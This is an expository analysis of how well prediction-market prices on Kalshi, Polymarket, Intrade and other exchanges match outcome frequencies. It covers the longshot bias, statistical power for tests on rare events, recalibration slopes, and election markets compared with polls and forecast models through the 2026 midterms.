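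Bürgi and colleagues describe this misjudgment as modest, and it is modest in percentage points. With β at 0.09, the average trader judges a 40 percent chance to be 40.9 percent. But the same trader judges a 5 percent chance to be about 9 percent and a 1 percent chance to be 5.4 percent, more than five times the true probability.

The model is also crudest for rare events. It assumes that traders' estimates follow a bell curve of the same width at every probability, so some traders have estimates below zero. The economists consider such traders uncommon and note that they act like others with extreme views. For an event with a 1 percent chance, however, they make up about 31 percent of all traders in the model. The model supports the idea that Kalshi's traders overestimate small probabilities, but its value of β is not a reliable measure of the error in a particular 1-cent price.

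### Polymarket and the choice of average

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what each purchase on Polymarket would have returned if the buyer had held it to settlement. They left out buyers who traded mostly with a few partners, a possible sign of wash trading, in which people trade among themselves to make a market look active. Purchases below 10 cents made up 18 percent of purchases in settled contracts but only 1.2 percent of the money, or $273.6 million. The average return on these longshots depends on what counts as one observation.

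| Averaging method | Return on longshots | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

The same purchases can produce both gains and losses. Suppose Polymarket lists 15 separate questions, each with a single contract at 5 cents, and buyers spend $100 on each. One of the 15 contracts pays off and returns $2,000. Suppose it also lists an election with ten minor candidates at 5 cents each. Buyers spend $250 on each candidate, and all ten lose.

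Buyers gained an average of 25 percent per event, since one of the 16 events earned 1,900 percent and the other 15 lost everything. Per contract, they lost an average of 20 percent, with one winner and 24 contracts that lost everything. Per dollar, they lost 50 percent, spending $4,000 and getting back $2,000. The election is one of the 16 events, but it accounts for 10 of the 25 contracts and $2,500 of the $4,000.

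The real data follow this pattern. Giving each event equal weight, however many contracts it has, raises the return by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting events by the money that buyers spent on longshots then lowers it by 23.4 points. Losses were heaviest in events with more than 25 contracts, where the average contract lost 34 percent, compared with 2.3 percent in events with a single contract. But returns did not fall steadily as the number of contracts rose, since contracts in events with two to five contracts gained 39.5 percent on average.

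Kalshi's data show a similar difference. The lines that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to different types of contract imply that a 5-cent YES contract wins about 4.6 percent of the time if it is the only contract in its event, and between 3.2 and 3.4 percent of the time if the event has several. The single-contract estimate has a margin of error of more than a percentage point either way, so this is weak evidence by itself.

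The contract average is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before their data ended in March 2026, the return per contract rose from −6.3 percent to +30.7 percent. The return per event rose to +27.8 percent, but the return per dollar stayed negative, at −24.4 percent.

The right average depends on the purpose. The return per dollar measures what buyers as a group would have lost by holding to settlement, but a few heavily traded events can dominate it. The contract average fits someone who picks a contract at random from the exchange's listings, where a single election may contribute dozens of entries. For someone judging a stand-alone question, such as whether a particular bank will fail, the closest match is the result for single-contract events, where the loss was small.

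### Small errors and large losses

The percentage losses look alarming partly because the prices are so low. Longshot buyers on Polymarket paid an average of 1.17 cents a share, and about 0.94 percent of those shares paid a dollar. Prices were off by 0.23 percentage points, but buyers lost 19 percent of what they paid because 0.23 cents is almost a fifth of 1.17 cents.

The average error can be positive or negative depending on whether researchers measure it in percentage points or as a return. Suppose a 1-cent contract wins 0.5 percent of the time and an 8-cent contract wins 9 percent of the time. The errors are −0.5 and +1 points, so on average the contracts win slightly more often than their prices imply. The returns are −50 and +12.5 percent, so the average return is negative. When every contract counts equally, the Polymarket data also have a positive average error, +0.24 points, and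 a negative average return, −6.3 percent.

The errors in percentage points were much larger in the middle of the price range than at the bottom. Shares priced around 35 cents won 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and those around 60 cents won 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error was never more than about half a point, and it changed direction between neighboring price bins. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe think this fits poorly with theories in which people misjudge tiny probabilities most, since the errors should then be largest and most regular at the lowest prices.

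Politics and technology both show losses on longshots, and sports does not.

| Category | Return per contract (95 percent interval) | Return per dollar (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3% to −9.4%) | −46.2% (−68.3% to −24.0%) |
| Technology | −20.7% (−35.7% to −5.6%) | −18.9% (−42.3% to +4.5%) |
| Sports | +2.4% (−0.9% to +5.8%) | +18.1% (−74.7% to +110.9%) |

Multiplying a contract's price by one plus the average return gives a corrected probability. If the average loss per dollar in politics applied equally to every cheap contract, a 3-cent price would mean a chance of about 1.6 percent. Using the average loss per contract instead would give 2.5 percent. The choice between these averages matters more than most other refinements, and neither average shows that the correction is the same at 1 cent as at 9 cents.

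Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked for conditions under which the losses disappear. If cheap contracts cost too much because sellers must tie up money, losses should be smaller in events where one deposit can back sales of several outcomes. Buyers of longshots lost 25.8 cents per dollar in such events, compared with 9.8 cents elsewhere. This result doesn't support the theory, but it also doesn't show that shared deposits make the losses worse, because the two groups contain different events. Makers lost 17.6 cents per dollar on their purchases, compared with 22.2 cents for takers. Contracts without trading fees also lost money.

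Experienced traders and those with less taste for longshots also lost money on them. When the two economists ranked accounts by earlier trading activity, the most experienced fifth lost 21.6 percent on longshots and the least experienced fifth lost 38.3 percent. They also ranked accounts by how strong a taste for longshots they had shown. The top tenth made more than a quarter of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22.0 percent, while everyone else lost 20.3 percent.

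### How many events a test needs

The interval around buyers' loss per dollar on Polymarket runs from a 47 percent loss to an 8 percent gain, despite 100.7 million purchases. Everyone who buys YES on the same contract wins or loses together, so even a million purchases of one contract provide only one observation of whether an event happened.

The purchases provide roughly as much evidence about the average return as 3,400 independent bets of equal size. An interval from −47 to +8 percent corresponds to a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A single bet at 1.17 cents that wins 0.94 percent of the time has a return with a standard deviation of about 825 percent, so it would take about that many bets to bring the standard error down to 14 points. Buyers spent money on longshots in more than 240,000 events, but the average is much less precise than that number suggests because so much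 of the money went to a small number of events.

The cheapest purchases cause most of the uncertainty. Without purchases at 2 cents or less, the loss per dollar is 23.8 percent and the interval narrows to between 12.8 and 34.7 percent. The evidence is therefore weakest at the prices where contracts on very unlikely disasters trade.

The simplest test uses contracts that have all settled NO. If n independent events each have a true probability of q, the chance that none happens is (1 − q)^n, which falls below 5 percent when q is greater than about 3/n. After 100 contracts without a YES, a researcher can therefore rule out rates above about 3 percent, but the true chance could still be 2 percent, which would make a price of 2 cents fair, or one in a thousand. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 such contracts, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

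More often some of the contracts pay off, and the question is whether they do so less often than the price implies. Suppose the price is p and the true rate is q. By a standard approximation, the number of independent events a researcher needs is

n = [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of rejecting a fair price to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the error if it exists. For contracts that cost 2 cents but win 1 percent of the time, the researcher needs about 1,300 events. Fairly priced contracts would win about 26 of them, and the overpriced contracts about 13. The researcher would reject the price if there were 16 wins or fewer.

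| Price | True win rate | Buyers' average loss | Independent events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5% | 50% | 240 |
| 5 cents | 3% | 40% | 810 |
| 5 cents | 4.18% | 16% | 5,300 |
| 2 cents | 1% | 50% | 1,300 |
| 1.17 cents | 0.94% | 19% | 16,000 |
| 1 cent | 0.5% | 50% | 2,600 |

Confirming Becker's win rate at a single price would take 5,300 events, as the third row shows. Confirming the result for Polymarket's longshots would take about 16,000 equally weighted events. The dollar-weighted average is only as precise as an equally weighted average of about 3,400 events, so its interval includes zero.

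There are far too few contracts on grave events to reach these numbers. Asterisk collected 2,821 contracts on risks, but nearly half of them would have to be independent and trade near 2 cents to show that contracts at that price pay off half as often as the price implies. Polymarket's whole technology category contained 1,016 events, at all prices, in more than three years.

Researchers can get around the shortage by fitting a recalibration slope, which uses evidence from other prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* does this with 429,000 contracts. The estimate for 2-cent contracts then depends partly on contracts at 30 or 60 cents, which are much easier to check. This works only if the error follows the same curve at every price, and on Polymarket the error changed direction below 10 cents.

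## How the error changes with subject and time to settlement

Average losses on longshots combine contracts that settle within the hour with contracts that settle in a year. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, separated them using trades from Intrade, an earlier real-money event market. They had 512,612 trades on 1,787 contracts about sports, politics and other subjects such as the Academy Awards, all opened between 2002 and 2007. They grouped the contracts into 597 independent contests because candidates in one race can't all win. They then drew ten trades at random from each contest so that the 2004 presidential race could not dominate the results.

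On Intrade, contracts priced at 20 cents won 15.3 percent of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents won 87.4 percent. The error was larger for trades made more than 100 days before settlement, while prices closer to settlement were reasonably accurate. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's prices also become more accurate as closing approaches. Intrade's 20-cent political contracts won only 10.9 percent of the time and its 80-cent political contracts won 92.8 percent, while its other contracts were only slightly off. The amount of trading made no significant difference to the error.

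Page and Clemen attribute the effect of time to the cost of tying money up, which also sets the limit on profitable selling described earlier. In their model, this cost keeps some traders out of the market. Suppose a dollar paid at settlement is worth about 91 cents today. When YES trades at 20 cents and NO at 80, YES is worth buying only for traders who put the chance above 22 percent, and NO only for those who put it below 12 percent. Everyone in between abstains. Under most ordinary patterns of opinion, more potential sellers of the longshot abstain than potential buyers, so its price rises.

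The model fails at the lowest prices. With the same discount, nobody should pay more than 91 cents for a NO share, so YES should never trade below 9 cents. Intrade's long-dated contracts did trade below 9 cents, and the bias appeared to fade near zero and one. Page and Clemen suggest that the few people still trading at those prices may enjoy gambling or want to influence what the public sees. Their estimates near zero also include trades at prices up to 10 cents away, so they don't isolate the bias at the lowest prices.

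### How much of the effect is tied-up money

Newer evidence on the cause is mixed. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week. The longer the wait for settlement, the further these prices were below a dollar. They used the highest prices at each length of wait to estimate the return that traders demanded for waiting. Adjusting for that return removed 48 to 88 percent of the relation between time and error. But they left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, so part of the estimated return may have been reasonable doubt about the outcome.

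Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language models as the traders. The models received the same information whether settlement was four days or two years away. The longer wait moved prices only 0.72 percentage points further from the true probability, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. If people traded like these models, most of the Intrade error would have come not from the wait itself but from other things that change with time, such as scarcer information or wider disagreement. But language models may be more patient and consistent than human gamblers, so the simulation is weak evidence about the size of the human error.

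In simulated markets, paying interest on positions removed about 83 percent of the accuracy loss caused by a longer wait for settlement. Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024, and Polymarket began paying it on selected contracts in September 2025, so most settled long-dated contracts in the archives traded without it. The error may now be smaller where an exchange pays interest.

### Recalibration slopes by subject

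To compare subjects and times, Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* uses logistic recalibration, which fits the equation

logit(P) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the price in dollars, P is the probability that the event happens, b is the recalibration slope, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The intercept a multiplies the odds by the same factor at every price, which captures any general tendency for YES to win more or less often than prices imply. If a is zero, the corrected odds are the odds in the price raised to the power b.

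Le started from 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and fitted slopes for each subject at nine times before settlement. These are the Kalshi slopes for six of them.

| Time to settlement | Politics | Sports | Crypto | Finance | Weather | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
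| 24–48 hours | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every time to settlement. Sports prices were close to accurate in the last week but much too close to 50 cents more than a month out. Weather prices were too extreme throughout the last two days, with slopes below 1. More than a month before settlement, every subject except entertainment had a slope above 1, meaning that prices were too close to 50 cents. The curve that Page and Clemen fitted to Intrade is equivalent to a slope of 1.25 overall and about 1.5 for a political contract near settlement, so the political pattern is at least two decades old.

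A political contract priced at 70 cents between a week and a month from settlement has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raised to the power 1.83, the odds become 4.71, a probability of 82.5 percent. If the contract is priced at 8 cents and is more than a month from settlement, the odds are 0.087. Raised to the power 1.73, they become 0.0146, a probability of 1.4 percent. Someone who bought many of these 8-cent contracts would lose about 82 percent of what they spent.

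Political prices were the worst calibrated of the six subjects on Kalshi, but they were still informative. They had the lowest Brier score, 0.119 against 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. They separated likely events from unlikely ones well, but understated how much the probabilities differed.

### How far to trust the political slope

The fit excludes every trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents, because a one-cent step there is a very large change in the odds. Applying it to a 1 percent event is extrapolation. With a slope of 1.73, a price of 1 cent would imply a chance of about one in 2,800. The bias fades at the ends of Page and Clemen's curve, and the errors below 10 cents on Polymarket are irregular. Both are reasons to doubt that the fit holds down to 1 cent.

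Even at 8 cents, the estimated probability depends heavily on which political contracts are used to calculate the slope. One of Le's checks included only the 2,859 Kalshi contracts, across all subjects, that traded at every stage from more than a month before settlement to the last day. This restriction lowered the slope for political contracts between a week and a month before settlement from 1.83 to 1.34. At that slope, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a 76 percent chance. The slope more than a month before settlement changed much less, and Polymarket's slope for that period was far lower than Kalshi's.

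| Political contracts more than a month from settlement | Slope | Probability at a price of 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all contracts | 1.73 | 1.4% |
| Kalshi, contracts traded at every stage | 1.63 | 1.8% |
| Polymarket | 1.08 | 6.6% |

These probabilities assume that a is zero. Political intercepts on Kalshi average almost exactly zero, but they reach about 0.5 in either direction for some combinations of time and trade size. An intercept that large would lower the 1.4 percent to 0.9 percent or raise it to 2.3 percent. The slopes are also uncertain, because many trades concern the same event. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise.

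Large trades account for much of Kalshi's political error. The slope was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The gap on Polymarket was smaller and could be due to chance. Committed partisans on both sides may be placing big bets that keep prices near the middle, but Le's data don't identify the traders and so can't confirm this.

Counting time back from the closing date can also distort results for contracts that can settle early. Suppose a contract on a coup has six weeks left, trades at a fair price of 5 cents, and would close on the day of the coup. If the coup is equally likely on any day, 30 of the 42 possible dates fall within the next 30 days. A researcher who counts back from the actual closing date would put purchases that win on those dates in the "under 1 month" group. The "over 1 month" group would keep nearly all the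 failures but few of the successes, so its win rate would be about 1.5 percent despite the fair price of 5 cents. Le measures time back from each contract's recorded closing time, so slopes for contracts on sudden events could be too high. Elections have fixed dates and avoid this distortion.

### Polymarket as a whole, sports and weather

*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, covers 188,509 settled Polymarket contracts with daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025. Its overall slope is 1.112, which would mean that events priced at 8 cents happen about 6.2 percent of the time. The bias appears in every subject and grows with time to settlement, though the results for two of the time bands were no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for related contracts. Prices were again most informative in politics and least informative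 in sports.

The thesis describes the bias as universal, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it most clearly in politics and crypto and not in sports. The thesis uses a slope that summarizes the whole range of prices, while Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked only at longshots and favorites, so sports prices could be slightly compressed overall without buyers of sports longshots losing money.

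Calibration also changes within a single game. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and ice hockey between March and May 2026. Prices matched outcome frequencies closely from four hours to half an hour before trading ended. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope rose to 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in hockey, and hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

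Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing positions overpay for the other side to limit their losses. Another possible explanation is that events finish early or late, as in the coup example. If a trailing hockey team scores a late equalizer, the game goes to overtime and trading continues. Purchases of that team made before the equalizer may then fall outside the last ten minutes, so the purchases of trailing teams left in that window are mostly of teams that failed to come back.

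Moshrefi also compared the prices of 12,639 parlays on separate games with the prices of their individual legs, using only legs from the period when single-game prices were accurate. Parlays of two to four legs cost about as much as their leg prices multiplied together. The typical premium over that product was 1 percent at five legs, 7 percent at eight and 31 percent at eleven, although very few parlays had ten legs or more. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24 percent of the time, so a parlay could be overpriced even when its legs were priced accurately. The premium could reflect buyers' love of risk or a margin that market makers add, and these data can't separate the two.

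Weather contracts can reverse the usual pattern. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, examined 2,189 sets of contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days before the daily peak, contracts at 10 cents or less were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before the peak, that error had largely disappeared, but contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points. Traders had become too sure of the most likely temperature. This agrees with Le's finding that weather slopes on Kalshi were below 1 in the last two days before settlement.

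Qiu and Qiu then tested a correction by fitting a flexible curve to prices from December to May and applying it to 310 events in July. The scores improved so little that the change could easily have been luck. That month, NO bets on the longshots won 97.8 percent of the time but still lost 0.23 percent after fees. A bias visible in past data may be too small, or too confined to one range of prices, for a general correction to improve new forecasts.

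### Unlikely political events with distant deadlines

For a political contract priced at 8 cents with months to run, data from Intrade, Kalshi and Polymarket all suggest that the true chance is below 8 percent, but the estimates in the table differ by a factor of nearly five. For contracts below 5 cents, there is good reason to estimate a chance somewhat lower than the price, but the slopes don't reliably show how much lower.

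The political archives also contain a lot of election trading. Unlike coups or emergency decrees, elections have a known date and a list of candidates, some of whom attract loyal buyers. On Kalshi, the slopes for Electoral College contracts ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 across the different times to settlement. Slopes for contracts on the Trump administration, which more closely resemble questions about sudden government action, ranged from 0.54 to 1.64. The strongest evidence of compressed political prices therefore comes from election contracts, which least resemble questions about a political emergency.

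Applying the same correction to every contract can make forecasts of sudden events worse. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, report that a week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, Polymarket's contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents. The contract with a December 31 deadline cost 75 cents, so traders expected a strike, but not so soon. Correcting the February contract with Polymarket's slope of 1.67 for political contracts between a week and a month from settlement would have lowered its implied probability from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

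Fan and colleagues also looked at 193 unscheduled geopolitical events that had a contract trading one day before the first report. Only 56 percent of those contracts were priced at 50 cents or more. Since the sample contains only events that happened, it can't show that prices were too low on average. But applying a slope above 1 would have made the forecast worse for every event priced below 50 cents.

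## Election markets against polls and statistical models

Event markets have their longest record and their most direct rivals in elections. Pollsters ask people how they intend to vote, and forecasters use statistical models to compute probabilities from polls and other data by a fixed procedure. Comparing market prices with these forecasts tests whether prices add any information to what anyone can already get from the polls, which a calibration chart does not show.

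### Iowa prices and polls

*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five US presidential campaigns between 1988 and 2004. It used contracts that pay one cent for each percentage point of the vote a candidate wins, so the price is a forecast of the vote share. The market price at the time of each poll was closer to the final result than the poll was 74 percent of the time, and the market beat the polls in all five elections when the forecast came more than 100 days ahead. Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* describes this as the longest-running academic study of the question.

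In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) argued that comparing market prices directly with polls is unfair to polls, because a poll measures current support while a price forecasts the election result. Early poll leads tend to shrink, so a forecast based on an early poll has to reduce the lead.

Erikson and Wlezien adjusted polls from the same five elections for how much early leads tend to shrink. Suppose a candidate has 60 percent support six months before the vote, and in past campaigns only a third of such a lead over 50 percent lasted until election day. The forecast is then about 53 percent. If forecasts made that early typically miss by four points, the candidate's chance of finishing above 50 percent is about 80 percent. The adjusted polls forecast vote shares better than the Iowa prices did, and the probabilities they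 derived from polls were more accurate than the prices of contracts on who would win. Traders saw more uncertainty than the polls justified, so they paid too much for candidates who were behind. The political recalibration slopes in the previous section are consistent with this.

In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild (2009) compared FiveThirtyEight's poll-based probabilities with Intrade prices for the 2008 campaign, after correcting both. To remove the favorite-longshot bias from the prices, he converted each one to a position on a bell curve, multiplied that position by 1.64 and converted it back, which turns a price of 10 cents into a probability of 1.8 percent. The corrected prices were more accurate than the corrected polls, mainly early in the campaign and in races whose result was in doubt. This evidence comes from a single election year, and the correction matters most at low prices,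 where it is hardest to check.

*Markets vs. Polls as Election Predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) reports that New York betting odds on presidential races before scientific polling began in the 1930s predicted results almost as well as polls did later. Once polls existed, market prices added no predictive information beyond them, because traders largely followed the polls. The accuracy of the early odds is mildly encouraging for markets on subjects that nobody can poll, though the New York bettors could at least see past elections, newspapers and rallies.

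### Closing odds from 2016 to 2026

The table shows the probability that markets and models gave the eventual outcome just before each vote. The market figures for 2016 to 2022 are rounded because exchanges differed by several points. Those for 2024 come from Economist Writing Every Day's *Big Win for Prediction Markets* (2024), and those for 2026 come from Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026).

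| Contest and result | Markets | Statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 president: Trump won | about 20% | 29% FiveThirtyEight, 15% New York Times, 2% HuffPost |
| 2020 president: Biden won | 60–65% | 89% FiveThirtyEight, 97% The Economist |
| 2022 Senate: Democrats kept control | 25–30% | 41% FiveThirtyEight |
| 2024 president: Trump won | about 60% | about 50% |
| 2026 House: Democrats won | 94–94.5% | 84–98% |
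| 2026 Senate: Democrats won | 75.5–76% | about 50–82% |

Multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to each result gives the probability it assigned to the whole run. From 2016 to 2024, this comes to 5.3 percent for FiveThirtyEight (using 50 percent for 2024) and 2.1 percent for the markets (using the middle of each range). The results were about two and a half times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's model as under the markets. This is weak evidence in favor of the models, and it depends on which model is used to represent them. Replacing FiveThirtyEight's 2016 figure with the New York Times model's 15 percent lowers the ratio to 1.3, and replacing it with HuffPost's 2 percent makes the results much more likely under the markets.

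HuffPost's forecast was the worst tail error in the table. A model that treats polling errors in different states as nearly independent assigns almost no probability to a candidate winning many states while trailing in all of them. Traders who suspected that the polls might all be wrong in the same direction could allow for this, and the market's 20 percent probability partly reflected that risk.

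The markets were also more favorable to Republicans than the main models in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Polls had underestimated Trump in 2016, and a trader who expected the same error again would have bid up Republican contracts. Arpitrage's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* compared FiveThirtyEight with PredictIt on eight Senate races in 2022 and on control of the chamber. It attributed the markets' loss to the absence of the systematic polling bias seen in earlier cycles. Adjusting for that bias looked right in 2024, when polls underestimated Trump again.

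### What the 2024 election showed

Both sides treated 2024 as the markets' great success. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) examined it with trading records that Kalshi gave them for October 4 to November 5, 2024. They averaged the daily Brier scores of each source's national forecast. Kalshi, Polymarket, the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185. Silver's new model, Silver Bulletin, scored 0.241, and FiveThirtyEight and The Economist each scored 0.252.

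Because Trump won, each score can be converted to a typical probability. The markets' scores correspond to a 57 to 59 percent chance of a Trump win, and the models' scores to about 50 percent. The gap is therefore seven to nine percentage points on one event, however many days go into the average. Averaging daily scores also rewards a forecaster who overreacts to news, if the news happens to favor the eventual winner.

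Crane and Strumpf also tested whether someone who believed a model and bet against the market would have made money, which avoids this last problem. If Trump's contract costs 60 cents and a model puts his chance at 50 percent, a believer in the model buys NO at 40 cents. This strategy lost money in every group of presidential contests and roughly broke even on Senate races. Kalshi also had better scores than FiveThirtyEight and The Economist in each of the seven battleground states and across nineteen Senate races. But Trump won all seven states, so a forecaster who gave him slightly higher chances everywhere would have scored better in all seven.

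In the House races, by contrast, FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than Kalshi. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and people traded less than $250,000 on them in total. Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by saying 50 percent every time, while FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. A trader who bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made a profit.

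The comparison also depends on when the forecasts are measured. Tangle found Kalshi's traders more accurate than the polls in seven of eight key races, the exception being Michigan, where the traders had been more confident of a Harris victory. Crane and Strumpf averaged over a month and found no such exception. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, argues that markets tended to overestimate Trump's chances while poll-based models underestimated them, though a single election result is not enough to establish this.

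### Clinton and Huang on four exchanges

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts from the Iowa markets, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket, covering the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and more than $2 billion of trading. Its main measure was the share of contracts that predicted the outcome better than chance, which for a yes-or-no contract means a price above 50 cents on the side that won. It found that on the eve of the election this share was 93 percent for PredictIt, 78 percent for Kalshi and 67 percent for Polymarket.

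This ranking surprised people because the exchange with the smallest stakes was the most accurate. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, while Polymarket had almost no limits. But accuracy here is the share of favorites that win, which depends on the questions an exchange lists. Suppose one exchange lists 100 contracts on which the favorite costs 93 cents, and 93 favorites win. Another lists 100 with favorites at 67 cents, and 67 win. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is 93 percent accurate and the second 67 percent. Crane and Strumpf scored the national race alone and found the reverse order, with PredictIt's score of 0.219 the worst of all the markets.

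Kalshi spokesman Jack Such raised the objection about calibration in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, and Clinton replied that accuracy was not really the point of the study. He was more concerned that exchanges priced the same contract differently and that the daily changes in those prices were largely unrelated. If political news moved the prices, they should have moved together.

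A trader can profit from such gaps without predicting the winner. If YES costs 57 cents on one exchange and NO on the same outcome costs 40 cents on another, buying both costs 97 cents and returns a dollar whoever wins. Clinton and Huang found that these opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when traders had the most information and money. Fees, money tied up on both exchanges and PredictIt's $850 limit made the gaps harder to close, and Polymarket did not accept US residents at the time.

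Clinton and Huang also found that in 58 percent of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. They interpret this as overreaction among traders. Some of it could be mechanical, because the last trade of the day may be at the bid or the offer, and a price that moves between the two will appear to reverse even if opinions stay the same. They also note that contracts on a Democratic win and a Republican win by 6 to 7 points sometimes rose or fell together, although only one can pay. Such moves can be rational, because news that the race was tightening should make both outcomes less likely.

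Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket still differ at times. Bell, a research project that continuously scores both exchanges, reports in its *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* a correlation of 88.6 percent between the two on elections that both list. Like a wide bid–ask spread, a gap of a few cents matters most for longshots.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 3, 2026 included hundreds of races on which forecasts could be scored. The New York Times compared markets with statistical models, and Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that for most of the race, markets "performed no better than election forecasts". Markets did better near election day, as forecasts and polls went out of date.

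Part of that late advantage may be speed, because a trader can react to news in minutes while a pollster needs days. Trading is also concentrated late, with the last five days accounting for 63 percent of a month's volume in the 2024 Kalshi data. Anyone who wants early warning of a rare event needs the price months ahead, when the midterm markets had no advantage over a free forecast.

The results most favorable to a model come from its own maker, G. Elliott Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, a seller of polling data and forecasts. He graded his model against seven rivals and the markets. Its final probability of a Democratic House was 98 percent, against 94.5 percent on Polymarket and 94 on Kalshi. Silver Bulletin was at 96 percent, and the other four models he listed were between 84 and 93. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin was at 82 percent, FiftyPlusOne at 79, and the two markets at about 76.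 Two models were ahead of the markets on each chamber, and most of the rest were behind.

These are the Brier scores that Morris calculated for the final forecasts:

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 0.0003 | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.0016 | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 0.005 | 0.13–0.23 |
| VoteHub | 0.012 | 0.13–0.23 |
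| Decision Desk HQ | 0.026 | 0.13–0.23 |

FiftyPlusOne's House score is more than ten times better than Kalshi's, but control of the House is one event. FiftyPlusOne gave a Democratic win a 98 percent chance and Kalshi's price implied 94 percent, so a Democratic win was only about 1.04 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast. If both forecasts stayed the same and the true chance were always 98 percent, it would take about 160 House elections on average, or more than 300 years, before the results were 20 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Kalshi's.

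Morris also reports that from August 1 his model beat Kalshi on all 95 days in both chambers. Those 190 daily wins depend on two results from one night, and the same national mood affected both. A forecast that stays slightly above the market's will score better every day if the event happens and worse every day if it does not.

Scoring individual races gives more evidence. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) reports that the newspaper's race-by-race scoring ranked his model first at almost every point before the election, with markets ahead only in the last days. In his own scoring, the model beat Kalshi on individual Senate races on 94 of 95 days, but the markets were slightly more accurate on House races for much of the summer. Even with hundreds of races, the results are not independent. If the polls had underestimated Republicans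 by three points everywhere, dozens of close seats would have changed hands together, and the forecaster with the more Republican numbers would have scored better in most of them.

### The 98 percent claim

Kalshi and Polymarket both announced after the midterms that the market favorite had won in 98 percent of races. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) points out that most of these races were easy to predict. About 270 of the 435 House members won by more than 15 points, and only around 70 won by 5 points or less. Kalshi even listed districts where the winner's margin exceeded 50 points.

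According to R Street, the Reason Foundation separated Kalshi's races by whether anyone had polled them, since people pay for polls mainly where the result is in doubt. Favorites won 99 percent of the 344 races without polls, which implies three or four losses, and 89 percent of the 210 races with polls, which implies about 23. Overall, they won about 95 percent, a little below the advertised figure.

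The share of favorites who won does not measure calibration, because it leaves out the prices. A winner priced at 51 cents counts the same as one priced at 99 cents. If 89% of favorites in the polled races won, an average price of 89 cents would have been right overall, 80 cents too low, and 95 cents too high.

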